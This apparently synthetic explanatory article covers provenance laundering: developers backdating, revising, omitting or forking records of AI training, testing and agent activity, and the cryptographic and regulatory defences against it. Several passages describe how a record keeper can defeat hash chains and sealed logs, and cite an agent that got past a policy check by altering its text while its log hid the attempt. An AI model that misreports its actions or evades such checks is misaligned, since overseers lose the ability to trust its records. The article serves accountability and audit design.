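# Provenance laundering: AI records kept by the party they describe

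## What provenance laundering is and who can do it

Provenance laundering is backdating, revising or selectively omitting records of an AI system's history, when done by the party those records describe or by someone that party controls. The records include lists of training data, training logs, test results, version histories and transcripts of what the system did in use. People outside the company that built a system rarely see the recorded events happen. Regulators, courts and customers read the records afterwards, and in most cases the company wrote them, stored them and chose which to hand over.

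In the art trade, "provenance" means the history of a work's owners and whereabouts. A good history makes a painting easier to sell, so some sellers invent one. The Art Newspaper (2020) recounts the British case of Myatt and Drewe, in which Drewe created false provenances between 1987 and 1996 and planted them in archives, including the Tate's, to fool auction houses. In the antiquities trade, a false history can also launder looted objects. *Constructing provenance with old collections* (2024) argues that someone built one around Cumberland Clark, a collector born in 1862, for recently looted tablets.

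The phrase "provenance laundering" has no settled meaning in writing about AI. Singh and Singhal (2026) use it for a fault in AI agents (language models that act through software tools), in which an agent saves text from an outside source in its memory and later acts on it as if it had an authority it never had. Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), a keynote to librarians, uses it for the way a model's training knowledge seeps into research on historical collections. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes "safety attribute laundering", which is close to Singh and Singhal's meaning, and *Launder-Bench* (2026) studies "code laundering", in which a coding agent rewrites software so that it behaves as before but no longer shows where it came from. None of these works is about a party that doctors the record of its own conduct, so a search for the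 phrase will mostly turn up research on other problems.

### The records, and who keeps them

Much of the trouble with AI records involves no deceit. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was in use that day, which prompt templates it used and who approved its release. In many real deployments, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

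Their remedy is an audit trail, "a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions". It starts before training, with the sources, licences and filtering of each part of the training data. It then covers the choice of a base model, any further training, the tests that justified release, each deployment and its settings, and any later incidents. Human decisions go into the same log as these events. Managers record an approval when they allow a model to proceed, a risk waiver when they excuse it from a normal control, and an attestation when they vouch for something, such as the licence on a dataset. Each of these entries includes an owner and a reason.

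Small programs called emitters sit inside the training and serving software and write an entry whenever something happens. The entries go into a store that accepts additions but not edits, and auditors can search it by model, dataset or deployment. An engineer attaches the paper's small working version to a common training tool by adding one argument to the script, and can also leave that argument out. The design helps an organisation that wants good records keep them in order, but it is less useful against an organisation that doesn't want them.

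The stages that Ojewale and colleagues list, together with the transcripts of agents and the documents that companies publish, make up most of a system's recorded history. Arrangements vary, but the usual ones look like this:

| Record | Usual writer | Usual custodian | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data list | Developer's data staff | Developer | Companies that build on the model, rights holders, regulators |
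| Training log | Training software that the developer runs | Developer, or a tracking service it pays | Engineers, auditors |
| Test results | Developer's test staff, sometimes an outside tester | Developer | Managers who approve release, regulators, buyers |
| Approvals and waivers | The manager who decides | Developer or operator | Internal reviewers, courts |
| Version and deployment history | Release software | Developer or operator | Incident investigators |
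| Usage logs and incident reports | Serving software, support staff | Operator | Regulators, injured customers |
| Agent transcript | The software that runs the agent | Operator | Auditors, anyone in a dispute over what the agent did |
| Published model documentation | Developer | Developer's website | The public, buyers, researchers |

A record's *subject* is the party whose conduct it describes, its *writer* is whoever first records the event, and its *custodian* is whoever stores the record. In most rows of the table, the subject is also the writer and the custodian. European law accepts this arrangement. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the documentation themselves for ten years, under duties that begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers must also keep the logs these systems generate automatically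 for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control.

Standards for the contents of these records are still being drafted. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that the templates therefore have no defined field for the controls around a model, such as a step where a person must approve an action.

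### Four manoeuvres and a forgery

A fictional developer runs five safety tests on a model on 3 March. The model passes three and fails the second and fourth. On 20 June the developer gives a regulator a report dated 3 March that shows the three passes and mentions no other tests. The developer's staff wrote the report in the week of 20 June.

The date is a case of **backdating**, which means presenting a record as older than it is. Every record has two times, when the event happened and when someone wrote it down. *The SPECIAL-K Personal Data Processing Transparency and Compliance Platform* (2020), a design for logging how companies handle personal data, has a separate field for each, but requires only the event time and recommends the other. In the example, the report carries the date of the tests, 3 March, although it was written in June. The difference matters because by June the author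 could know what the regulator would ask about, which was impossible in March. A more blatant case would be a company that writes its risk assessment after an accident and dates it to the week before launch.

**Revision** means changing an existing record without showing the change. For example, an engineer opens a stored results file, changes "fail" to "pass" and saves it under the old name. The fictional developer has not done this yet, but would have to if the regulator asked for the original results file and the developer wanted it to match the report.

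**Selective omission** leaves out events or results while everything shown is true, as with the three passes in the report. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent whose log shows the email it finally sent but omits the earlier steps. The agent had first tried to send a different email, triggered a policy check, tried again with altered text and got a person's approval on that second attempt. An auditor reading the log cannot tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or had succeeded in getting round a rule.

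In a **split view**, the keeper of a record shows different versions of it to different readers. A company might give its board a training-data list that includes pirated books and give a court a list without them. Each list looks fine on its own, and the deception comes out only if somebody compares the two. If the fictional developer had sent all five results to its insurer, it would also have created a split view.

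**Fabrication**, recording something that never happened, is related to these four but works differently. A log entry for a sixth test that nobody ran is a false statement, so an investigator can check it by looking for the test machine, the staff rota or the bill for computing time. Selective omission leaves no such statement to check. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that AI agents leave behind, sorts bad records into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. It doesn't include backdating or split views, because nobody can find them by looking at the entries of a single record. An investigator needs to know when the record was created to detect backdating, and needs a second copy to detect a split view.

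### Honest loss

Records also go missing by accident. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a firm's policy lets its AI agent email a document outside the firm only under a permission that a person has approved, and a separate server logs those permissions. The agent's log names no permission for one email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving files to new storage. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to call this a breach of policy, because the permission may well have existed even though the surviving records don't show it. Zhao's auditor returns a verdict of undecidable on the email and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

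Dai and colleagues found a case in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. They had not tampered with the program. It accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or edit a file) per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, the program rejects the reply, returns a message requesting a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the message. For this reason or one other, the saved records of 19 out of 28 runs with one company's model lacked calls that the model had made, though everything in the records was accurate and they looked complete.

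To a reader this looks exactly like selective omission, because the two differ only in intent, which a log file doesn't record. The fictional developer can exploit that by telling the regulator that two results vanished when it changed its testing software, and nothing in the report refutes the story. A safeguard that exposes a gap therefore does not prove that anyone lied. Somebody still has to decide whom the doubt should count against, and Zhao leaves that question to readers. There is a fair case for counting it against the custodian, who was the only party able to prevent the loss, but such a rule would also punish firms for honest accidents.

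### Hashes, signatures and chains

Most technical safeguards are based on the *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A regulator who received the hash of the five-result file in March could check in June whether a file from the developer was the same one, without having seen the results in the meantime. Some systems also use the hash as the file's name, which is called a content address.

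Anyone can compute a file's hash without knowing a secret, including a person who has just edited the file. A hash therefore helps only if the reader got it from somewhere the editor could not change it.

A *digital signature* ties a file to a key. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they publish. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

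Suppose the developer, the party under suspicion, signs its June report and the regulator successfully verifies the signature. The regulator now knows that someone with the developer's key signed these exact contents. It still knows nothing about the two missing tests or when the report was signed. The developer typed the date in the file, so establishing the date requires a timestamp from someone else.

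The same limit applies to all signed provenance. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) examines C2PA, a standard for attaching signed histories to images and other media, and warns that a history can pass validation and still contain arbitrary claims. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) leaves "insider provenance forgery" out of its numerical tests because cryptography alone offers no defence once a signing key is compromised. A subject that launders its own records has an easier task than that insider, because it signs with its own key and doesn't need to steal one.

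Signing still helps. The developer cannot later disown the three-pass report, and if a former employee produces a signed copy of the five results, the developer would find it very hard to explain why both files exist.

A *hash chain* extends the idea from one file to a growing log. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. Writing H for the hash function, the five tests in the example would give:

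- h₁ = H(test 1, "GENESIS")
- h₂ = H(test 2, h₁)
- h₃ = H(test 3, h₂)
- h₄ = H(test 4, h₃)
- h₅ = H(test 5, h₄)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the word GENESIS is used instead, as in Ojewale and colleagues' library. If the developer changes test 2 from "fail" to "pass", the entry no longer matches the stored h₂. If the developer then updates h₂ to match, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the last entry. A checking program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch.

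But the developer has the log and the hash function, so it can recompute h₂ to h₅ in well under a second. It can also delete tests 2 and 4, link the remaining three entries into a new chain, and sign that. The new chain passes every check. Only a person who had written down the old h₅ in March could tell that it had replaced an earlier chain. A stored hash like this, which sums up the whole log at one moment, is called a *checkpoint*. In Zhao's teaching case, a firm's chained and signed agent log verifies correctly but lists three emails where the mail system recorded four. Zhao notes that without a checkpoint held elsewhere, nobody can rule out a rewritten chain.

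Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays their trail's chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened it since it was written. This is too strong for a log that has never left the developer's hands, because someone could cut the last ten entries off the chain and the shorter chain would show no mismatch. They suggest signatures and outside anchoring for stronger deployments, and of the two, outside anchoring is the one that protects against a dishonest custodian. They also call the timeline complete only "relative to the stored log".

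That qualification separates two properties. *Integrity* means that the entries in a log have not changed since someone wrote them. *Completeness* means that every relevant event got into the log, which a subject's own log cannot establish by itself. *Auditable Agents* grades integrity on a four-step scale (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed) and measures missing actions separately. The separation is right because the fictional developer's log could reach the top step while omitting both failures. *Janus* (2026) describes a signed log from which an auditor can re-derive each of an agent's recorded decisions, and acknowledges a related weakness, that the system cannot detect a compromised logger.

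### Developers, agents and their custodians

The subject in the example is a company, which has months to reconsider its files, staff who can rewrite them, and commercial or legal reasons to do so. This kind of laundering usually happens after the event, so an honest version once existed, and someone may have a copy.

In an AI agent, the software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, both carries out the model's tool calls and records what happened. A false or missing entry can therefore arise as the record is being written, before there is anything to seal. When Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its own record as it ran, the hash chain over that record still verified, because no accurate version had ever existed for the chain to protect. This can also happen without anyone intending it, as the SWE-agent gaps show.

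One response is to stop relying on the agent to write its own record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, records every tool call in a log that it only adds to, with fingerprints of the files the agent read and changed. This is an improvement when the agent is careless. But the log sits in the project folder, under the scientist's control, so a journal editor who doubts the scientist rather than the agent has the same problem the regulator had with the developer.

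Whether a record is independent therefore depends on who is under suspicion. Zhao's firm has three logs, one each from the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so the gateway is a *second writer*, a recorder outside that party's control that logs the same events. If a regulator suspects the whole firm, the suspect also controls the gateway, because the firm's IT department runs it and exports its log.

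This is why controlling a custodian matters as much as being one. A developer can pay a storage company to hold its test results but keep the administrator's password. It can also hire an outside tester under a contract that lets the developer decide which results anyone else sees. Someone else is then formally the custodian, but the developer can still delete or withhold results.

Even real separation between a record's keeper and the party it describes doesn't guarantee that the record is true. Drewe did not own the Tate's archive, but he still got false papers into it. If the fictional regulator ran a perfectly secure archive and filed the developer's report there on 20 June, the archive would preserve the report's three passes and its false date.

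## Timestamps against backdating, 1991–2009

The fictional developer could put 3 March on a report written in June because the date in a file is only text. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with how scientists dated their work on paper. They wrote entries in order in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, left no page blank, and had a notary stamp the book from time to time. Tampering left marks on the paper, and someone else had seen the pages. Neither protection carries over to a digital file, which anyone can alter without leaving a trace on the disk.

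Haber and Stornetta's time-stamping service uses two tools from the previous section, hashes and digital signatures. The customer sends only the document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate, so it has nothing to store. A simpler service would keep a copy of each document and note when it arrived, but it could then read every document and would have to store them all without losing any.

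Collusion was still possible, since a timestamping service that takes a bribe can sign any date. "How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (1991) describes two ways to come close to a service that would be "unable to issue incorrect time-stamps even if it tries to".

### Linked certificates

In the first scheme, every certificate contains part of the one before it. Suppose that on 3 March a service receives request 41 from a law firm, request 42 from the developer and request 43 from a pharmacist.

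1. The developer computes y₄₂, the hash of its file with all five test results, and sends it with its customer number.
2. The service returns a signed certificate, C₄₂ = (42, t₄₂, id₄₂, y₄₂; L₄₂). This contains the sequence number, the time, the customer number, the hash and some linking information, L₄₂ = (t₄₁, id₄₁, y₄₁, H(L₄₁)). The linking information repeats the time, customer number and hash from the law firm's request and adds a hash of the law firm's own linking information.
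3. When the pharmacist's request arrives, the service puts y₄₂ into her certificate in the same way and tells the developer her customer number.

A regulator that doubts the developer's certificate can ask the pharmacist for her certificate and check that it contains y₄₂. If the regulator suspects the pharmacist too, it can go on to customer 44, or work backwards from the law firm.

Suppose that in June the developer bribes the service to issue a certificate dated 3 March for the report with three passes. That report has a different hash from the original file, and the pharmacist has held a certificate containing the original hash since March. The service would have to make the new report produce the old hash, which is infeasible. Giving a document a future date also fails, because a certificate dated 1 July must contain the hashes that other customers submit just before it, and nobody knows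 those yet.

A corrupt service can still invent a chain of customers long enough that the regulator gives up before reaching a real one. The scheme therefore needs genuine customers who keep their certificates. A second version links each request to the next *k* requests instead of only one, so any of *k* later customers can confirm it.

### Witnesses that the document picks

The second scheme needs no central service. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short input into a long, random-looking sequence, always the same one for the same input. The developer feeds in its document's hash and reads the output as a list of *k* customer numbers from a public directory. It then sends the hash to those *k* customers, and each returns a signed message with the time, which together form the timestamp.

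A forger has to find a document whose hash selects only dishonest customers as witnesses. With k witnesses and a fraction ε of customers dishonest, this takes ε⁻ᵏ tries on average. If half the customers are dishonest and there are 20 witnesses, that is about a million tries, which a laptop could make by adding spaces to the document until one version works. With 80 witnesses it is about 10²⁴, too many to be feasible. Even if 90% of customers are dishonest, 500 witnesses raise the number to roughly 10²³.

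The scheme requires hundreds of strangers to answer quickly whenever anyone wants a timestamp. It also assumes that the share of dishonest customers stays below some limit. A developer that could register as many customers as it liked would break that assumption by itself.

### Trees and newspapers

Checking a linked certificate can mean following the chain through many customers. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) shortened this check with a structure now called a *Merkle tree*, which Ralph Merkle had earlier used for directories of encryption keys. The service combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, is left. It publishes only the root.

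Take eight documents with hashes a₁ to a₈, where the developer's five-result file is document 3:

- a₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂), a₃₄ = H(a₃, a₄), a₅₆ = H(a₅, a₆), a₇₈ = H(a₇, a₈)
- a₁₋₄ = H(a₁₂, a₃₄), a₅₋₈ = H(a₅₆, a₇₈)
- root R = H(a₁₋₄, a₅₋₈)

The developer keeps its file and three other hashes, a₄, a₁₂ and a₅₋₈. These are the siblings that the service combined with the developer's branch on the way up. The developer also notes whether each one goes on the left or the right. In June the regulator takes the file and the three siblings and computes:

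1. a₃ = H(file)
2. a₃₄ = H(a₃, a₄)
3. a₁₋₄ = H(a₁₂, a₃₄)
4. R = H(a₁₋₄, a₅₋₈)

If the result matches the root published in March, the file was in the tree in March. A different file would produce a different root unless someone had found two inputs with the same hash. The three siblings form an *inclusion proof*, which reveals nothing to the regulator about the contents of the other seven documents. Each doubling of the tree adds one sibling, so a proof for one document in a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

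All of this depends on the regulator having the true root. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root each day in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter every copy. The company Surety put the idea into practice. It has run a chain of hashes since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which has photographs of Haber in 2018 holding *The New York Times* with that day's hash circled in red.

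A chain is still useful where the exact order of entries matters, as in a laboratory notebook, because it establishes that order more directly than a tree does. Bayer and colleagues imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the last hash of each period to an outside service. The service would build trees from many companies' hashes, and randomly chosen witnesses would sign the roots. If the fictional developer had sent h₅, the last hash of its five-test chain, to such a service on 3 March, it could not have passed off a rebuilt chain as the original in June.

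Timestamps also have to outlast the hash functions they use. The 1991 paper proposed renewing an old certificate by restamping it with a newer method before anyone broke the old one. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. An old certificate contains only the document's old hash, so a forger who could produce two documents with the same old hash could swap one for the other, and the renewed certificate would fit both. The owner therefore has to restamp the document and the certificate together. The correction mattered because researchers have since broken MD4, the hash function the 1991 paper gave as a practical example.

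### Signed tokens, qualified timestamps and blockchains

The timestamp that most software now uses is simpler but requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines the format. The customer sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and a reference to the authority's own rules. The token may also include the accuracy of the authority's clock.

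The format does not require tokens to be linked to one another, so anyone with the authority's private key can produce a valid token for any date. Adams and colleagues warn that after a key theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones, or that customers get tokens from two authorities. They also allow an organisation to run an authority for internal use. If the fictional developer did that, its tokens would be little better evidence for the regulator than a date the developer had typed itself.

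EU law supervises timestamping authorities so that people can trust them. Under the eIDAS regulation, approved providers can issue *qualified* timestamps. Courts presume that the date on these timestamps is accurate and that the stamped data have not changed since, so a party that disputes either has to bring evidence.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, plans to use these timestamps for AI agents. A checkpoint program between an agent and its tools compares each tool call with a signed permission and records the decision in a hash chain. At intervals, the operator gets a timestamp for a Merkle root that covers the latest entries, first under RFC 3161 and later from a qualified provider. Racioppi is still building the system and reports no measurements, but notes that an operator can suppress entries before they are timestamped. With hourly timestamps, a dishonest operator has up to an hour to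 edit the log. The remedies are shorter intervals or a second party that also signs.

A public blockchain can take the place of the newspaper. Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta's work, stores its transactions in a chain of blocks, with copies on computers around the world. To anchor a log, its keeper pays a small fee for a transaction that contains the log's Merkle root. To change that transaction after others have added more blocks, a forger would have to redo the computing work for every block since, while the rest of the network kept adding new ones. The times on the blocks are approximate but easily accurate enough to tell March from June. A private blockchain doesn't offer this protection if its only computers belong to the developer and its partners.

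### Earliest and latest dates

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not when it was written, which could have been years earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a timestamp only as evidence against backdating. The fictional developer could not get a March stamp for its June report from an honest service. But it could submit the report without a stamp, and the regulator could object only if a rule had required results to be stamped on the day of the test.

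To show that a file is *no older* than a certain time, its author has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. A date isn't enough, because the author could have written it in advance. If a file contains the unpredictable root that a time-stamping service published at time T₁, and the file's own hash goes into another root published at time T₂, someone must have completed the file between T₁ and T₂.

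This lower bound doesn't prevent backdating, since in June the developer can look up the root for 3 March and copy it in. It can help stop a developer from presenting an old result as new, such as last year's test of an earlier model, but only if the value affects the work. If the developer pastes this morning's root at the top of an old report, the bound applies only to the file, not to the tests. If the regulator issues a random number and the developer must use it to choose the test questions, the answers to those questions must have been produced after the number was issued.

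A developer can cheat in two ways even if the timestamp is perfect. The first is to falsify a record and stamp it promptly. If an engineer changes "fail" to "pass" on 3 March and stamps the file a minute later, the stamp will always verify. The second is to stamp several versions and reveal only one. On 3 March the developer could stamp both the file with five results and a report with three passes, then wait to see which it needs. RFC 3161 makes this easy because it forbids a token from identifying the customer who asked for it. An inclusion proof doesn't help either, since it doesn't show who submitted the other documents in the tree. The 1991 certificates did include customer numbers, but a developer could open a second account. Clinical trial registers address the problem differently, by asking researchers to enter a trial before it starts.

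Haber and Stornetta thought that timestamps could also protect records they called "tamper-unpredictable". For example, a company produces thousands of documents, and a few turn out years later to be incriminating. If the company has routinely stamped them all, it is too late to change those few by the time it learns which they are. To save money, it could hash each day's documents into one log and stamp the log, which would also show whether any had since gone missing. An AI developer's data lists and release approvals fit this description quite well, but a failed safety test doesn't, because the people who ran it know within minutes that the result is bad and can leave it out of that day's log.

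### Stock options and the two-day rule

Evidence that early deposit reduces backdating comes from US executive pay. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares fell to $20 on 15 March and stood at $35 on 1 April. A company that decides on 1 April to grant options, but writes 15 March on the paperwork, gives the executive an immediate gain of $15 a share. The company wrote and kept the record, and before August 2002 it often did not have to show it to outsiders for months.

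*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) looked for traces of this in share prices around 5,977 option awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. Lie separated scheduled awards, which came at about the same time each year, from unscheduled ones, and compared each company's share price movements with the predictions of a standard market model. Relative to those predictions, shares fell by an average of 3% over the thirty trading days before the 1,668 unscheduled awards, then rose by 2% in the next ten days and by almost another 2% in the twenty after that. For scheduled awards, the fall and the rise were only about 1% each.

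Other economists had attributed such patterns to executives who knew that good news was coming. Lie tested this by examining the part of the return that came from the market as a whole. Executives may know next week's company news, but they are unlikely to know where the whole market will go. Yet the market-driven part of the return was also unusually low just before unscheduled awards and unusually high just after them. Either executives could predict the market over a few days, or someone had chosen some of the dates with hindsight. Lie could not entirely rule out such predictions, and he warned that his method was of little use for identifying particular companies.

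A change in the law then allowed a better test. Executives had often been able to wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant. From 29 August 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, required them to report it within two business days. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after that date. Before the change, shares fell by 5.6% in the thirty days up to the grant and rose by 3.7% in the thirty days after it. Under the new rule, the fall and the rise were both 1.0%.

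They then divided 3,735 grants made under the new rule, at companies of all sizes, by how quickly the executive had reported them:

| Time from grant to report (trading days) | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| One or less | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three | −3.14% | +7.31% |

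The figures in the first row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If executives had foreseen good news or timed its release, the pattern should have appeared no matter how quickly they reported. Investors also watched executives more closely after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, which might explain some of the drop since 2002. But Heron and Lie point out that this cannot explain why prompt and late reports differed within the same period.

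Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common backdating was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return in the twenty days before the grant from its return in the twenty days after. Without manipulation, about half of these differences should be negative. If a fraction *p* of grants is manipulated and the differences for those grants are all positive, the share of negative differences is *q* = 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*. In the full sample, about 43% of the differences were negative, so an estimated 13.6% of grants were manipulated.

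Backdating is most profitable for unscheduled grants priced at the market. An estimated 23.0% of these were backdated or otherwise manipulated before the two-day rule, and 10.0% after it. Under the new rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for late ones. Other forms of manipulation, such as granting options just before good news, seem to have added little to these figures, because the estimate for grants reported within one day was only 0.3%.

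An outside party received the record soon after the event and noted when it arrived, which was enough to remove most of the backdating without cryptography. The two-day deadline still left some room to choose a better date, and the rule did little where people ignored it, since backdating was about as common among late reports as it had been before the rule. Some executives must have reported late because they were backdating, so the gap between prompt and late reports overstates how much an earlier deadline would change any given executive's behavior. The fall from 23.0% to 10.0% across all grants doesn't have this problem, although other things changed in those years too.

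For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to send the hash of every test result to an outside party within a day. The option studies are good evidence that this would make backdating harder, but not that it would make the results true or complete, because the SEC's timestamps showed only the reporting delay. Backdated options also left a pattern that Lie could find years later, because share prices are public and the companies that chose the grant dates could not rewrite them. A backdated test report leaves no such pattern for an AI regulator to find, and if nobody outside the developer received its hash at the time, there may be nothing to compare it with.

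## Sealed logs and content addresses against silent revision, 1997–2009

A timestamp requires someone to send a hash to an outsider each time something needs protecting. In the 1990s, many computers that kept logs seldom connected to a trusted machine. An electronic wallet, for example, might connect to its bank only now and then, and had to protect its own log entries in between. Cryptographers worried that an intruder could take over such a device and edit the log to hide the break-in.

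An intruder who alters a log can recompute its hash chain to match. Sealing each entry with a secret key doesn't help if the key is still on the device when the intruder arrives. In a 1997 technical report, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed repeatedly replacing the key and erasing the old ones. They called the resulting property *forward integrity*, meaning that someone who steals the current key still cannot alter entries sealed with earlier keys without detection. Bellare and Yee (2001), a broader study of how to limit the damage from a stolen key, included access logs as one application.

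### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey designed a complete logging scheme of this kind in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) and published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. The scheme relies on a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Only people with the key can make or check the code.

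Suppose the fictional developer's test computer uses the scheme on 3 March, and the regulator runs the trusted machine at the other end. Leaving out the set-up records and the rules on who may read what, the log grows like this:

1. The test computer and the regulator share a random secret key, A₁.
2. The computer encrypts the result of test 1, which gives E₁, and extends a hash chain: Y₁ = H(Y₀, E₁). Y₀ is a block of zeros.
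3. It seals the chain with a code, Z₁ = MAC(A₁, Y₁), and stores E₁, Y₁ and Z₁ in the log.
4. It computes the next key, A₂ = H(A₁), and erases A₁.
5. It does the same for test 2 with A₂, and so on. After test 5, the only key left on the computer is A₆.

Hashing works in one direction, so someone who has A₆ can compute A₇ but not A₅. To change test 2 from "fail" to "pass", an intruder who arrives after test 5 would have to replace Y₂ to Y₅ and seal them again, which requires the erased keys A₂ to A₅. The regulator still has A₁, so it can compute every key and find the codes that don't match. When the log is finished, the computer writes a closing entry and erases its last key. After that, nobody can add an entry without detection.

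Schneier and Kelsey also note that no such scheme can control what is logged after an intruder takes over the computer, which will then write "whatever the attacker wants it to write". Cryptography also cannot prevent anyone from deleting entries; it can only reveal that they are missing. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as paper. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

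They also point out that a computer with a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine doesn't need the scheme, because it can send each entry immediately after writing it. An AI developer's computers nearly always have such a connection, so if the developer keeps its test results in-house until June, it does so because nobody made it send them out sooner.

### When the logger is the suspect

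Forward integrity protects log entries written before a break-in. It assumes the computer was trustworthy when it wrote them and an attacker took over later. Schneier and Kelsey list among the possible uses a computer whose controller might later want to "rewrite history", but the scheme protects against that person only if nobody has saved the old keys.

The fictional developer controls the test computer from the start, so on 3 March it can copy A₁ before the software erases it. In June it computes A₂ to A₅ from the copy, writes a new log with three passes and a closing entry, and seals every line correctly. The regulator recomputes the codes and finds nothing wrong. Erasing a key leaves no evidence, so the regulator cannot tell from the log whether it happened.

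The scheme gives some protection against a developer that kept honest records in March and decided to alter them in June. Much laundering probably starts that way, since people seldom know when they make a record whether it will later embarrass them. If the software actually erased the keys and the regulator already held A₁, the developer can no longer forge a passing result for test 2. But a routine snapshot of a virtual machine copies its memory, including any key in it, so even a careful company may find an old key in its backups.

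Another drawback of a MAC is that the same key makes and checks the codes, so the regulator could forge the developer's log as easily as check it. In a dispute, the developer could accuse the regulator of forgery. Later designs use public keys, which let outsiders check a log without being able to write one.

### Cutting off the end

An intruder often cares most about the last few entries, which may describe the break-in. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, argued that neither Bellare and Yee's scheme nor Schneier and Kelsey's protects these entries. If the intruder deletes the last ten, the codes on all the earlier ones remain valid. The intruder cannot add entries from that point, because doing so would require erased keys, but can end the log there. The trusted machine then receives a shorter log without a closing entry, as it would after a crash. To detect the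 deletion, it would need the expected number of entries. Writing entries at fixed intervals could help, but most logs record events as they happen.

Ma and Tsudik found a subtler problem in Schneier and Kelsey's method for letting a visiting auditor check a log still on the untrusted computer. Suppose the trusted machine already has entries 1 to 100, and an intruder breaks in just before entry 200.

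1. The intruder rewrites entries 101 to 199 and recomputes the hash chain through them. The old codes stay in place, because the intruder lacks the keys to replace them.
2. From entry 200 onwards, the intruder has the current key and seals every entry correctly.
3. At entry 250, the auditor follows the hash chain, finds it unbroken, and sends only the last hash and the last code to the trusted machine.
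4. The trusted machine confirms that the code fits, and the auditor accepts 99 false entries.

Schneier and Kelsey had reasoned that a correct code on the last hash authenticates everything before it, but this is no longer true once an intruder has the current key. The trusted machine can still detect the fraud when it receives the whole log, provided it checks every code.

Ma and Tsudik's design folds each new code into one running code for the whole log and erases the separate ones. To hide the removal of the last ten entries, someone would need the running code from ten entries earlier, which no longer exists. linuxmanpag.es' *secure logging* documents a tool based on a similar idea, which discards each entry's key after use and keeps one code for the entire log in a separate file. This approach has the same weakness as erasing keys when the computer's owner wants to alter the log. A developer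 that copied the log and the running code after test 3 can restore both after test 5.

### Logs that others have to audit

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) dropped the assumption that the logger is honest when the log begins. The logger alone builds and signs the log, using events sent by other programs, the *clients*. After each event, the logger must return a signed checkpoint, which the client must immediately pass on to auditors, because a client that kept its checkpoint to itself could later help the logger remove the event.

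The auditors can demand an inclusion proof for any event, which works much as it did for timestamps. They can also demand proof that a newer checkpoint covers everything an older one covered, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, but it is now usually called a *consistency proof*. A *history tree*, which is a Merkle tree that can grow, keeps this proof short.

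Suppose the fictional developer logs the first four tests by noon on 3 March, and an auditor receives the root at that point, R₄. By 20 June the log also contains test 5, a risk waiver and a release approval, which makes seven entries. Writing a₁ to a₇ for the hashes of the entries and □ for an empty place, the tree looks like this:

- a₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂), a₃₄ = H(a₃, a₄)
- R₄ = H(a₁₂, a₃₄)
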